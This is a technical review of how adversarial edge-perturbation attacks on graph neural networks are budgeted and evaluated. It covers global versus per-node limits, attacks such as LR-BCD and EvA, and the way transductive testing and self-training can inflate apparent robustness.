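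A weak attack rarely flips a GNN's prediction before the true class changes, so the GNN is still counted as robust when it keeps that prediction afterwards. Label propagation gains little from this because its prediction changes at about the same point as the class. A strong attack usually flips the prediction before the class changes, which leaves less room for the two scores to diverge. This is another reason to use attacks designed for the particular model, as Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend. GR-BCD, the only attack in the comparison that used the victim model's own gradients, left the least over-robustness.

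It also limits how much earlier research is in doubt. A study that compared defences under strong adaptive attacks probably ranked them correctly, even if its budget allowed many class changes, but one that relied on random links, or on edits designed for a different model, may have ranked a defence highly because it ignored the graph. The combined score also needs careful interpretation. Depending on $K$, it put label propagation, the link-ignoring network with label propagation, or the link-ignoring network alone at the top, and no GNN was among the best. But the link-ignoring network alone was right only 57.2% of the time at $K = 0.5$, which is too low to justify choosing it for its robustness.

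### Beyond two classes

The percentages come from homophilous graphs with two classes and a single pair of edge probabilities. In a graph where linked nodes tend to differ in class, links to the other class would strengthen the evidence for the original class, so the attacker would have to add links within the class instead. With seven topics, as in Cora, false links spread over several topics would be weaker evidence than the same number aimed at one. The CSBM also treats every link within a class as equally informative, although a citation to a paper's direct predecessor is presumably better evidence of its topic than a citation to a textbook. The 99.4% figure is therefore not an estimate for Cora, but the mechanism probably carries over, because most papers in Cora have few links and a budget of degree plus two always allows more changes than a paper has links.

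In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) tested graph transformers, which let each node draw on all the others, not only its neighbours. They encountered a related problem with CLUSTER, a dataset of random graphs. Each graph has six groups of nodes with only one labelled node per group, and the model must assign every node to its group. Even random edge changes did noticeable damage, which Foth and colleagues attribute to an "inherent fragility of the data". When they inspected the stronger attacks, they found that most of the edits involved the six labelled nodes. Rewiring those nodes removes the information that identifies the groups, and no model could recover it.

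They therefore ran a second version of the attack that could not change the labelled nodes' links. For fake-news detection, they required the altered graph to remain a valid tree of retweets and used only existing users as new nodes. Neither rule guarantees that the true class stays the same, but each excludes edits for a reason specific to the task, which a limit on the number of changed edges can't do.

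Other work still defines admissible changes by counting. *EvA* (2025) presents an evolutionary attack that limits how much each node's degree may grow, so that the changes stay imperceptible.

In *AHSG*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) start from the argument that edge budgets and degree tests don't preserve a node's meaning, and try to build an attack that does. They train a GCN on the clean graph and use its first-layer output as a description of each node. They assume that part of this description is shared by the whole class and part is specific to the node. The attack replaces a node's description with a weighted mix of descriptions from its own class, which should preserve the shared part, and adjusts the mixing weights to mislead the later layer. It then searches within a budget for edge changes that produce the new descriptions.

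To check the result, Yuan and colleagues ran the attack on CSBM graphs, where the Bayes classifier can detect class changes, and report that it preserved the meaning relevant to the class. On Cora, Citeseer and Cora-ML, however, the only safeguard against class changes is the GCN's own internal description of the nodes. Gosch and colleagues found in their experiments that a GCN's predictions can stay the same after false links have changed the most probable class. Its internal description may also stay nearly the same, in which case an attack that preserves the description could still change the class.

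## One budget for the whole graph or a limit for each node

In the CSBM experiments, each attack had one target and a budget tied to that target's degree. In many other studies, each attack targets a set of test nodes at once and has only a global budget, such as 5% of the graph's edges. The attacker can then make many of the changes at a few nodes, and researchers disagree about whether an evaluation should prevent this by also limiting the changes at each node.

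### The case for counting edges

A global edge budget is the simplest of the rules discussed so far. Anyone can check it by comparing two lists of edges, without labels, a trained model or a statistical test. It doesn't assume that degrees follow a power law or that linked nodes share a class, so it applies to any graph. If two studies attack the same graph with the same number of changes, readers can compare the results directly.

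Edge counts also put attacks and guarantees on the same scale. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that an attack gives an upper bound on a model's robustness, while a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted change can alter a prediction, gives a lower bound. If an attack with a given budget leaves 70% of predictions correct, and a certificate for the same budget guarantees that 60% stay correct, the model's worst-case accuracy is between 60% and 70%. If the attack had to obey an extra rule that the certificate ignored, 70% would still be an upper bound, but probably a looser one, because an attacker without that rule might do more damage.

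The other argument is that a robustness test should measure the worst case. Every extra rule removes graphs from the perturbation set, so it can only raise the worst-case accuracy or leave it unchanged. A researcher who wanted a defence to look good could choose a rule that excludes the changes the defence handles badly. Mujkanovic and colleagues used only an edge budget. They allowed changes to 5% of all edges for evasion attacks on the whole test set, 2.5% for poisoning attacks, and as many changes as the target has edges for attacks on single nodes.

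But the defences they tested had looked robust because earlier studies hadn't designed attacks against them, not because the earlier perturbation sets were too small. A study can search for the strongest possible attack and still limit which perturbed graphs it allows. The worst case shows a fault in the model only if the correct label stays the same, and limiting the number of changed edges doesn't ensure that.

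### What 5% of Cora-ML allows

In their paper on adversarial training, Gosch and colleagues object that a global budget lets the attacker replace the whole neighbourhood of many nodes. On Cora-ML, for example, they equate a 5% budget with 798 changes, although the average node has 5.68 links and most have fewer than three.

Cora-ML has 7,981 undirected edges, however, and 5% of that is 399. The figure of 798 matches a count of both directions. An edge between papers $u$ and $v$ appears twice in the adjacency matrix, as $A_{uv}$ and $A_{vu}$, so the matrix has 15,962 nonzero entries, and 5% of those is 798. Mujkanovic and colleagues allow for this by writing the budget as

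$$\|\tilde{A} - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta$$

where the left side counts altered matrix entries and $\Delta$ is the number of altered edges. Gosch and colleagues also write that earlier budgets commonly exceeded the average degree by a factor of 100 or more. For this example the factor is 70, not 140.

The objection still holds with the smaller number. Each added link has two ends, so 399 additions give the attacker 798 ends, enough to attach three false links to each of 266 papers, over 9% of the graph. If the attacker chooses papers with one or two genuine links, all 266 end up with more false links than genuine ones.

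Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with global budgets of 10% and 25%, and found that many of the successfully attacked nodes had more edges altered than their original degree. They call this a majority in the text but only "a notable amount" in the figure caption. They note that studies of single targets don't allow changes far beyond the target's degree. In the CSBM experiments, changes that large usually altered the node's true class.

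The percentages are also hard to compare because researchers calculate them from different totals. The table shows what 5% means under three definitions if the attacker targets 281 papers, a tenth of those in Cora-ML. The last two rows are estimates that assume randomly chosen papers with an average number of links.

| Study | Total from which the percentage is taken | Size of the total | Changes at 5% |
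|---|---|---|---|
| Mujkanovic and colleagues | All edges | 7,981 | 399 |
| *EvA* | Edges with at least one end at a target | about 1,516 | about 76 |
| Gosch and colleagues | Half the sum of the targets' degrees | about 798 | about 40 |

The same 5% budget can therefore allow ten times as many changes in one study as in another. In the experiments of Gosch and colleagues, even a 25% budget on Cora-ML allows only about 200 changes.

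### Adding a limit at every node

Researchers working on certificates had combined global and local budgets since 2019, but Gosch and colleagues knew of no attack that combined both when targeting many nodes at once. They developed one, locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent (LR-BCD), by extending projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which has only a global budget.

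Both attacks give each possible edge change a number between 0 and 1, as PGD does. Cora-ML has almost four million possible changes and larger graphs have far more, so the attacks work on a random block of them at a time. The block size was 500,000 on all but the largest graph. Each of the 400 main rounds has four steps:

1. Take a block of possible edge changes and treat all others as zero.
2. Adjust the numbers in the direction that most increases the model's error. If $P$ holds the current numbers, $\ell$ is the attack's loss and $\alpha$ is the step size, the new numbers are $S = P + \alpha\nabla\ell(P)$.
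3. Reduce the numbers where necessary so that they fit the budget. This step is called the projection.
4. Replace the changes whose number is now zero, and at least the lowest half of the block, with new random ones.

The attacks differ mainly in the projection. PR-BCD finds the closest set of numbers whose sum is within the global budget, in effect by subtracting the same amount from every number and cutting the results off at 0 and 1. After the last round, it uses each number as the probability of making the corresponding change.

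Finding the closest set is much harder with a separate limit for every node. LR-BCD instead sorts the changes from the highest number to the lowest and goes down the list. It accepts a change if enough remains of the global budget and of the local budgets for the nodes at both ends of the edge. In most of the experiments, the local budget for a node of degree $d_u$ is $\lfloor d_u/2 \rfloor$, half the degree rounded down.

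For example, five papers, A to E, have 4, 2, 3, 6 and 1 links. Their local budgets are 2, 1, 1, 3 and 0, and the global budget is 2. In the final selection, each accepted change uses one unit of budget.

| Candidate edge | Number | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.9 | Accept | All three budgets have room |
| B–D | 0.8 | Reject | B has used its one change |
| A–E | 0.7 | Reject | E may not change at all |
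| A–D | 0.6 | Accept | A and D have room, and one global change is left |
| C–D | 0.4 | Reject | The global budget is spent |

With the global budget alone, the attacker would take A–B and B–D, which gives B as many false links as it has genuine ones.

In the earlier rounds, a change uses only as much budget as its value. Accepting A–B leaves B with a budget of 0.1, which is too little for B–D, whose value is 0.8. The pseudocode for LR-BCD skips such a change, while the paper's main text describes reducing its value.

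Going down the list doesn't always find the best combination. If A had three links instead of four, its local budget would be 1. LR-BCD would accept A–B and then C–D, for a total of 1.3, although B–D and A–D would also fit the budgets and add up to 1.4.

If a paper has only one link, its local budget is half of one, rounded down to zero, so the attacker can't change any of its links. A new edge counts against the budgets of both papers it connects, so such a paper can't be used as a false neighbour either. This rules out some of the most damaging links, because a GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few links. The attacker can still cause an error at a paper with one link, but only by changing links further away. On OGB-arXiv, a much larger citation graph, Gosch and colleagues set the local budget to a quarter of the degree, which protects the links of every paper with three or fewer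 links.

Limiting changes at each node to half its degree makes class changes less likely but doesn't rule them out. If a paper has four links, all to its own topic, adding two false links to another topic leaves a majority of four to two. If one of the four links goes to another topic, adding two false links to that topic produces a tie. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to find the best local budget, and leave the choice to experts on each application.

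### How much damage remains

Gosch and colleagues trained GCNs in the inductive setting and attacked them with a budget of 25%. The table shows the percentage of test nodes classified correctly, averaged over three random splits.

| Graph | No attack | Global budget only (PR-BCD) | Global and local budgets (LR-BCD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.5 | 38.0 | 48.5 |
| Cora | 79.9 | 44.1 | 47.9 |
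| Citeseer | 72.0 | 38.0 | 45.3 |
| Pubmed | 77.4 | 39.3 | 52.8 |
| WikiCS | about 75 | 30.2 | 35.4 |
| Squirrel | 42.0 | 6.9 | 15.8 |
| Heterophilic block model | 62.0 | 47.1 | 45.1 |

On the six real graphs, the GCN's accuracy was 4 to 14 points higher when the attacker had to respect the local limits, but most of the damage remained. On Cora-ML, for example, accuracy fell by 34 points, compared with 44.5 under the global budget alone. The GCN's vulnerability is therefore not just a result of attackers replacing whole neighbourhoods.

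The gap depends on the budget. On Cora-ML, the two attacks were equally strong at 5%, with accuracies of 66.2% and 66.0%. At 10%, the accuracies differed by less than two points. A 5% budget allows about 40 changes here, which the attacker can probably spread over enough papers to stay within most of the local limits.

On the heterophilic block model, a CSBM in which most links join nodes of different classes, the attack with local limits appears slightly stronger. The limits can't give it a real advantage, because every graph they allow is also allowed under the global budget, so a perfect search would do at least as well without them. The difference is two points and the standard errors are almost five, so it could easily be chance. The GCN is also a poor model for this graph. Even before the attack, its accuracy was only 62%, whereas the best classifier that ignored the links would reach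 about 76.5% with features this informative.

### The constraint or the search?

LR-BCD might also do less damage because its search is less effective, rather than because its perturbation set is smaller. Gosch and colleagues checked this by running LR-BCD on Cora-ML with unlimited local budgets. It performed about as well as PR-BCD, and they concluded that the greedy projection is suitable. But without local limits, greedily taking the changes with the highest numbers always gives the best selection. The experiment therefore doesn't test the projection when local limits apply, which is when it can miss the best selection.

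The gradient search itself appears to be imperfect. On OGB-arXiv, with budgets of 1% and 2%, LR-BCD did slightly more damage than PR-BCD to two normally trained models. PR-BCD could have made the same changes, so its search must have failed to find them.

*EvA* gives a reason why gradients mislead. A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change to one edge, but an attacker has to add or remove whole edges, usually several at once. Two changes that each lower the loss can raise it when combined. The paper's attack, also called EvA, therefore uses a genetic algorithm:

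1. Create a population of random sets of edge changes, usually 1,024, each within the budget.
2. Apply each set to the graph and measure the model's accuracy.
3. Pick random pairs of sets and keep the more damaging one of each pair as a parent.
4. Build new sets by joining parts of two parents' lists.
5. Replace about 1% of the entries with random changes, aimed at targets that the model still classifies correctly.

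The attack normally repeats this for 500 rounds, which takes about half a million model evaluations. Dai and colleagues had used a genetic search on graphs in 2018, but with a different measure of success. With a 15% budget on Cora-ML, a basic version of the search left a GCN with 75.1% accuracy. Using accuracy as the measure lowered this to 44.4%, and also targeting the random changes lowered it to 37.7%. The usual loss, cross-entropy, can increase when the attacker makes wrong predictions even more wrong, which wastes part of the budget.

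A second version, EvA-Local, also limits the changes at each node to half the node's degree. The table gives a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML in the inductive setting. Its accuracy was 81.1% before the attacks. The percentages follow *EvA*'s definition of the budget, so they allow roughly twice as many changes as the same percentages in the previous table.

| Budget | EvA | PR-BCD | EvA-Local | LR-BCD |
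|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74.8 | 76.4 | 75.1 | 78.5 |
| 5% | 53.0 | 66.5 | 60.2 | 71.1 |
| 10% | 42.0 | 58.5 | 56.1 | 64.4 |
| 20% | 35.4 | 47.2 | 52.9 | 57.4 |

Both gradient attacks had made the GCN look more robust than it was. EvA-Local did about as much damage with a 5% budget as LR-BCD did with 15%. But the gap between the two perturbation sets was wider under the stronger genetic attacks. At a 20% budget, the local limits made a difference of 17.5 points for the genetic attacks and 10.2 for the gradient attacks. A weak search in LR-BCD is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap on Cora-ML.

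The results on Pubmed are mixed. With a 15% budget, accuracy was 40.5% under EvA and 49.3% under PR-BCD, while with local limits it was 61.0% under EvA-Local and 56.8% under LR-BCD. The gradient attack was therefore stronger within the local limits, although the main text of *EvA* describes its own attack as consistently better. According to its appendix, many sets on Pubmed contain edges that break a local limit, and replacing these edges with random ones adds so much noise that the search makes little progress.

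On Pubmed, the best attack within the local limits and the best attack with only the global budget differ by 16.3 points, but nobody knows how close either is to the worst case. The gap would narrow if someone found a better attack within the local limits, and widen if someone found a better one with only the global budget. Even when EvA didn't have to stay within the local limits, it broke them less often than PR-BCD, so a strong attack doesn't have to concentrate its changes on a few nodes.

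### What a model learns from each kind of attack

The perturbation set also matters for defence. In each round of adversarial training, the developer attacks the current model and then trains it on the altered graph. If the attacks replace whole neighbourhoods, the model can become more robust to them by relying less on each node's neighbours.

Gosch and colleagues examined this with GPRGNN, a GNN that learns how far to spread information. It first computes a row of class scores for each paper from its words alone. If $H$ holds these scores and $\hat{A}$ is the GCN's matrix of weights between neighbours, the prediction is

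$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{10} \gamma_k \hat{A}^k H\right)$$

The learned weight $\gamma_0$ sets how much a paper's own scores count, $\gamma_1$ sets how much the scores one step away along the links count, $\gamma_2$ those two steps away, and so on. A GCN does not learn such weights because it mixes neighbours in a fixed way.

After the model was trained against attacks with a 20% global budget, nearly all its weight was on $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$, with a little on $\gamma_4$. The weights for odd numbers of steps were close to zero. Gosch and colleagues explain that the even steps mainly carry a paper's own information, which travels to a neighbour and back. The model had also switched from smoothing out differences between neighbours to emphasising them. When the training attacks had local limits, the model kept its general tendency to smooth and made more use of the links. On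 a small friendship network from a karate club, the model trained without local limits almost ignored the links. Gosch and colleagues consider such a model very robust but not very useful as a GNN.

The accuracy figures support local limits in training less clearly. The table shows results for GPRGNN on Citeseer, with a budget of 25% for the test attacks. All the adversarially trained models also used self-training, in which an ordinary model first predicts labels for the unlabelled papers and the final model then trains on those predictions as well.

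| Training of GPRGNN | No attack | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| Self-training only | 73.7 | 63.7 | 57.6 |
| Against LR-BCD | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
| Against PR-BCD | 72.6 | 68.5 | 64.3 |

Self-training alone accounts for more than half of the improvement in every case. Each adversarially trained model did best against the attack it had trained on, and Gosch and colleagues use this to argue that the perturbation set should fit the application. But the pattern doesn't hold on Cora, Cora-ML and Pubmed, where the models trained without local limits were more accurate under both attacks at 25%. Their lead under LR-BCD was 1.6 to 2.3 points, small compared with the standard errors.

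The models trained without local limits also lost little accuracy on clean graphs, with a drop of 2.5 points on Cora and less than a point on Cora-ML and Pubmed. This is surprising if the models hardly use the links. Self-training may partly explain it, because the labels it supplies come from a model that did use the links, and the final model can learn to predict those labels from words. The learned weights are therefore stronger evidence for local limits in training than the measured accuracy is.

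### Budgets in recent papers

Recent studies set budgets in different ways. *EvA* (2025) uses global budgets of 1% to 20% and reports results with a local limit separately. Jo and colleagues (2025) also go up to 20%, but as a share of all edges. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) uses budgets of 500 to 1,500 edges, while Ngo and colleagues (2026) report results for a single change to one target.

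Some budgets are far larger. In their study of graph transformers, Foth and colleagues used only a global budget in their main experiments on edge changes. On Reddit Threads, where the task is to classify online threads as discussions or not, they allowed up to 80% of the edges to change, and the accuracy of most models fell almost to zero. The nodes have no features, so a model can use only the pattern of replies, and an attacker with this budget can change most of that pattern. Foth and colleagues also compared the models at much smaller budgets.

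*EvA* also argues that the same percentage budget is less realistic on a large graph, because it permits many more changes. The paper adds tests with budgets of 0.1% to 1% on OGB-arXiv, which has about 170,000 papers. In another test on a large graph, the attacker controls 1,000 randomly chosen nodes and tries to change the predictions for 1,500 others, like someone who has bought 1,000 accounts on a social network.

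## Testing on a graph the model saw in training

The result of an attack depends on what the model saw in training as well as on the edge budget. If an evasion attack follows transductive training, the model has already trained on the clean version of every test node and its links. Gosch and colleagues argue in their paper on adversarial training that this combination is flawed. Only the attacker changes the graph between training and testing, so a model could get a perfect robustness score by ignoring anything new.

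Studies often combine transductive training with evasion attacks, partly because Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed come from research on transductive learning. Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier studies of adversarial training for GNNs, all of which trained transductively and tested evasion attacks. Only one also tested poisoning.

### A model that stores the clean graph

A graph of six papers shows the problem. Three are about neural networks and form the chain N1–N2–N3, and three are about theory and form the chain T1–T2–T3. Only N1 and T1 have known labels, and the abstracts are too vague to help. Suppose the model gives each unlabelled paper the topic of the labelled paper the fewest links away. On the clean graph, all four predictions are correct.

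After training, an attacker with a budget of two edits deletes N1–N2 and adds N2–T1. N2 and N3 are now connected to T1 and not to N1, so the model classifies both as theory. A second model works the same way but keeps a copy of the graph it trained on and uses that copy in place of any graph it receives.

| | N2 | N3 | T2 | T3 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, clean graph | Neural networks | Neural networks | Theory | Theory | 4 of 4 |
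| Ordinary model, attacked graph | Theory | Theory | Theory | Theory | 2 of 4 |
| Storing model, attacked graph | Neural networks | Neural networks | Theory | Theory | 4 of 4 |

The storing model would also get all four right if the attacker replaced every link.

Gosch and colleagues prove that this works for any GNN. Let $f$ be the GNN, $G$ the clean graph and $\mathcal{B}(G)$ the perturbation set. Nodes 1 to $m$ have known labels, and nodes $m+1$ to $n$ are the test nodes. The number of errors without an attack, and the largest number an attacker can cause, are

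$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(f) = \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(G)_i \neq y_i], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(f) = \max_{\tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(\tilde{G})_i \neq y_i]$$

where $y_i$ is the true label of node $i$. If $f^{\text{mem}}$ is the version of $f$ that stores $G$, the first proposition is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(f) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(f^{\text{mem}}) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(f^{\text{mem}})$$

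Storing the graph leaves the accuracy unchanged and makes the robustness perfect, in the sense that no attack can add an error.

The second proposition concerns adversarial training, which tries to find the GNN with the smallest $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$. This is normally a hard problem, because every change to the model can change which attack is worst. Let $f_*$ be the GNN with the fewest errors on the clean graph. Then

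$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(f_*^{\text{mem}}) \leq \min_{f} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(f)$$

so no GNN, however its developers trained it, can do better under attack than $f_*$ with a stored copy of the graph. The proof assumes that the attacker may also leave the graph unchanged, which all common perturbation sets allow. A GNN therefore makes at least as many errors in the worst case as on the clean graph. The lowest possible $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ can't be below the lowest possible $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$, and the storing version of $f_*$ reaches that limit.

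Ordinary training only approximates $f_*$, because it has no access to the test labels. But the proposition still shows that robustness is trivial to achieve under this test, because a developer who has an accurate model can make it robust by storing a copy of the graph.

### When new nodes arrive

Neither proposition holds in the inductive setting. The model trains on $G$, and the test uses a larger graph $G'$ with a set $I$ of new nodes. The quantity to minimise is now an average over all the ways in which the graph could grow:

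$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(G',\,y')}\left[\max_{\tilde{G}' \in \mathcal{B}(G')} \sum_{i \in I} \mathbb{1}[f(\tilde{G}')_i \neq y'_i]\right]$$

The loss in the appendix by Gosch and colleagues contains the clean graph $G'$ instead of the attacked one, which must be a mistake. A stored copy of $G$ doesn't include the new nodes' links, and those links differ from one possible $G'$ to the next. The same formulation also covers graphs whose existing links change over time and tests on an entirely new graph.

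In the example, suppose N3 joins the graph only after training, with a link to N2. The attacker deletes that link and adds N3–T1. The storing model can restore the links among the five old papers, but the attacker hasn't changed those, and the model has no record of N3. It must either use N3's current links and predict theory, or classify N3 from its vague abstract alone.

In an inductive test, a model with a stored copy of the training graph can still undo changes to links between old nodes. The first attack on the six papers, which deleted N1–N2 and added N2–T1, would fail here because both edits involve only old papers. *EvA* makes this point about edits with both ends in the training graph, so its evolutionary attack only searches for edits with at least one end among the nodes under attack. Chen and colleagues likewise skip edges from the training graph when they choose edge changes.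 An attack without such a rule can waste part of its budget on edits that a model with a copy could undo.

### How self-training leaks the clean graph

None of the earlier defences literally stored the graph, and none achieved perfect robustness. But many used self-training, which can have a similar effect. The labels that the first, ordinary model predicts for the unlabelled nodes are called pseudo-labels, and the final model treats them as if they were correct. When developers combine self-training with adversarial training, the objective becomes

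$$\min_{f} \max_{\tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f(\tilde{G})_i,\, y_i\big) + \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \ell\big(f(\tilde{G})_i,\, f'(G)_i\big)\right\}$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss and $f'$ is the ordinary model that supplied the pseudo-labels. The new model $f$ sees only attacked graphs $\tilde{G}$, but the pseudo-labels $f'(G)_i$ come from the clean one. In the transductive setting, the second sum runs over the test nodes. The model therefore learns, for each test node, the answer that the clean graph supports.

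Gosch and colleagues separated the effects of adversarial training and self-training by training GCNs on Cora normally, with each method alone, and with both. The adversarial training used PGD attacks that changed 10% of the edges, following a method that Kaidi Xu and colleagues published in 2019. Most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training to it helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the model less robust. The pattern was the same for other GNNs, on Citeseer, and when the training attacks changed 5% of the edges.

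### Almost constant accuracy under any attack

A more flexible model can exploit the leak almost completely. GPRGNN learns how much weight to give each distance along the links, and it can set these weights so that the links hardly matter. Gosch and colleagues trained it on Cora with pseudo-labels and a training attack that could make as many changes as the graph has edges. The table shows the model's test accuracy in percent. FGSM is a simple attack that uses the gradient to change one edge at a time.

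| Attack | No changes | 5% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.0 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| PR-BCD | 82.0 | 81.8 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 81.4 |
| FGSM | 82.0 | 81.8 | 81.3 | 81.0 | 80.6 |

The model lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy, even at the largest budget. Results were similar on Cora-ML and Citeseer, where it lost less than a point. A GCN trained the same way lost accuracy rapidly, presumably because it has to mix in the neighbours' features in a fixed way.

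Gosch and colleagues explain that GPRGNN had learned to behave like a network that ignores edges, by memorising which words go with which pseudo-label. An attacker who changes only edges doesn't change any paper's words, so the model's predictions stay the same.

The accuracy supports this explanation. A network that ignores edges usually does far worse than a GCN on Cora with so few labels. GPRGNN could reach 82% without relying on the edges at test time because it had in effect memorized the pseudo-labels, which an earlier model had produced using the clean graph's edges.

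### The same training with unseen papers

In the inductive experiments by Gosch and colleagues, self-training can't leak anything about the test papers, because they aren't in the graph when the first model makes its predictions. The table shows percentage accuracy on Cora under PR-BCD. The adversarial training also used PR-BCD, with a budget of 20%.

| Model and training | No attack | 10% | 25% |
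|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 79.9 | 59.1 | 44.1 |
| GCN, self-training | 80.5 | 62.3 | 48.7 |
| GCN, self-training and adversarial training | 81.0 | 62.9 | 49.1 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 81.8 | 64.3 | 52.0 |
| GPRGNN, self-training | 82.7 | 69.2 | 60.8 |
| GPRGNN, self-training and adversarial training | 79.9 | 71.9 | 66.3 |

With both kinds of training, GPRGNN lost 13.6 points at a budget of 25%, compared with 0.4 points under the same attack in the transductive test. The difference doesn't measure the leak precisely, because part of it may come from the training budgets, which were 20% and 100%. GPRGNN is clearly no longer almost perfectly robust, but it is still much more robust than an ordinary GCN.

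With GCN, self-training again provided nearly all of the gain and adversarial training added about half a point, even though no pseudo-label belonged to a test paper. Self-training must therefore also help in a way that doesn't depend on the leak, perhaps because the model learns from many more papers. So the fact that self-training provided most of the gain in the transductive test doesn't by itself prove a leak. GPRGNN's almost constant accuracy is much stronger evidence of one.

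### Defended models look less vulnerable than they are

Defended models look less vulnerable than they are when they are trained transductively and then tested with an evasion attack. They see the clean graph during training, and a defence can use it against the attack, but it wouldn't be available for new nodes. Some defences may not use it, but the robustness score doesn't show which ones do. The test is therefore a poor way to rank defences, because a model that stored the clean graph and used it in place of the attacked one would beat all of them.

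An excessive edge budget can instead make a model look less robust than it is. If an edit changes a node's true class and the model's prediction changes with it, an ordinary robustness score wrongly counts this as a failure. A transductive study with a large global budget may contain both errors. There is no reason to expect them to cancel out, because testing on the training graph mainly favours models that can memorise, while an excessive budget penalises models that follow the links.

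Transductive testing probably has little effect on a GCN with no defence, because ordinary training does little to make the model memorise anything about the unlabelled nodes. In the one-edit experiment by Ngo and colleagues, Nettack was almost as successful against a GCN by evasion as by poisoning. Evasion should have been far less successful if training on the clean graph had protected the GCN much. Early demonstrations that GNNs are vulnerable are therefore less open to this objection than later claims that a defence works.

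### Should the model retrain on the attacked graph?

Zügner and colleagues had noticed the underlying problem in 2018 but proposed a different solution. A transductive model uses the test data in training, so they considered attacks on a model with fixed weights "not realistic" in this setting. The model should retrain on the changed graph, which makes the attack a poisoning attack. For a target $v$ with original class $c_0$, their attacker looks for the changed graph $G'$ that maximises

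$$\max_{c \neq c_0} \left(\ln Z^*_{v,c} - \ln Z^*_{v,c_0}\right), \qquad Z^* = f_{\theta^*}(G'), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;\, G')$$

Here $Z^*_{v,c}$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$, $\theta$ is the set of model weights, and $L$ is the training loss. For an evasion attack, which Zügner and colleagues mention as a simpler variant, the only difference is that the training loss uses the original graph instead of $G'$.

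Poisoning removes the memorisation problem because the defender never receives the clean graph. In the example with six papers, the defender would train on a graph that already had the false link N2–T1 and lacked N1–N2. A memorised copy of that graph would contain both changes. Pseudo-labels would also come from the altered graph, so they could no longer leak information about the clean one.

Chen and colleagues reply that a fair poisoning test requires a definition of unnoticeability, which nobody has. Without one, they argue, a defender who receives only the altered graph can't tell how badly it has been poisoned, or whether the labels still fit the nodes. The degree distribution isn't enough to tell, because shuffling the features among the nodes would leave the degrees the same but completely change the graph's meaning. An attacker could also make medical papers cite many linguistics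 papers, which is unlikely in a real citation network, and a result on such a graph would be weak evidence about robustness in practice.

Chen and colleagues therefore recommend evasion attacks until someone finds a proper definition. Training must then be inductive, because transductive learning requires the same graph for training and testing, and an evasion attack makes the two graphs different.

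The difficulty raised in the reply is real, but it also applies to evasion attacks. In the CSBM experiments, evasion attacks with ordinary budgets often changed a node's most probable class. A study of evasion therefore needs a rule for admissible changes as much as a study of poisoning does.

Zügner and colleagues motivate their work with spammers who add false information to social networks and fraudsters who manipulate online reviews. Defenders who collect such data can't always avoid getting false links along with the genuine ones. Poisoning is then the relevant threat, even if a fair test is hard to define.

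The two groups still agree that transductive training should not be combined with an evasion attack, the setup that Gosch and colleagues criticise. Zügner and colleagues would change the attack, while Chen and colleagues would change the training.

### Graphs that really are fixed

Some graphs are complete and known before anyone trains a model. For example, an archive might want topics for the unlabelled papers in a closed collection. Transductive learning suits this task well, and withholding some papers from training would waste information.

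If the archive has a trustworthy copy of the graph, storing it is a sensible defence that provides real robustness. The archive could even compute every topic once and keep the list. But the copy would protect even the most fragile GNN equally well, so an evasion test would not help the archive choose a GNN. The remaining danger is that someone altered the graph before the archive copied it, and only a poisoning test covers that.

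Many graphs lie between these cases. In a social network, the accounts being examined may already exist while their friendships keep changing. A model that restored the old graph would undo the genuine changes as well as the attacker's. Gosch and colleagues consider evasion attacks most relevant when data change naturally in this way, because an attacker can then hide among legitimate changes. A useful test should include some legitimate changes, so that a model loses accuracy if it rejects everything new.

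### What researchers test now

Gosch and colleagues credit the earlier Graph Robustness Benchmark (Zheng and colleagues, 2021) with raising the problem of remembered training data for injection attacks. Chen and colleagues adopted the benchmark's protocol, in which the defender trains on the training nodes and the links among them, and the full graph appears only at test time. The attacker can see the graph and the training labels but not the defender's model, so the attack must use a surrogate model.

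Gosch and colleagues use a similar split but keep many unlabelled nodes in the training graph. On most graphs, they choose 20 labelled nodes per class for training and 20 per class for validation, and reserve 10% of all nodes for testing. They leave the validation and test nodes out of the graph until each set is used. On Cora, about 16% of the papers are therefore missing during training, and if these have typical numbers of links, more than a quarter of the links are missing too. This gives the model less to learn from, and each test covers only about 250 papers.

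*EvA* (2025) accepts the argument about memorisation. In its experiments, the training graph is part of the validation graph, which is part of the test graph. The paper also repeats the warning that adversarial training and self-training can give a false sense of robustness in the transductive setting.

Moving to new nodes is harder for conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of one. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A developer sets aside some labelled examples for calibration and finds the score that, say, 90% of their true labels reach. For a new example, the set contains every label that reaches this score. This set includes the true label with at least 90% probability, provided the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't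 affect their joint probability.

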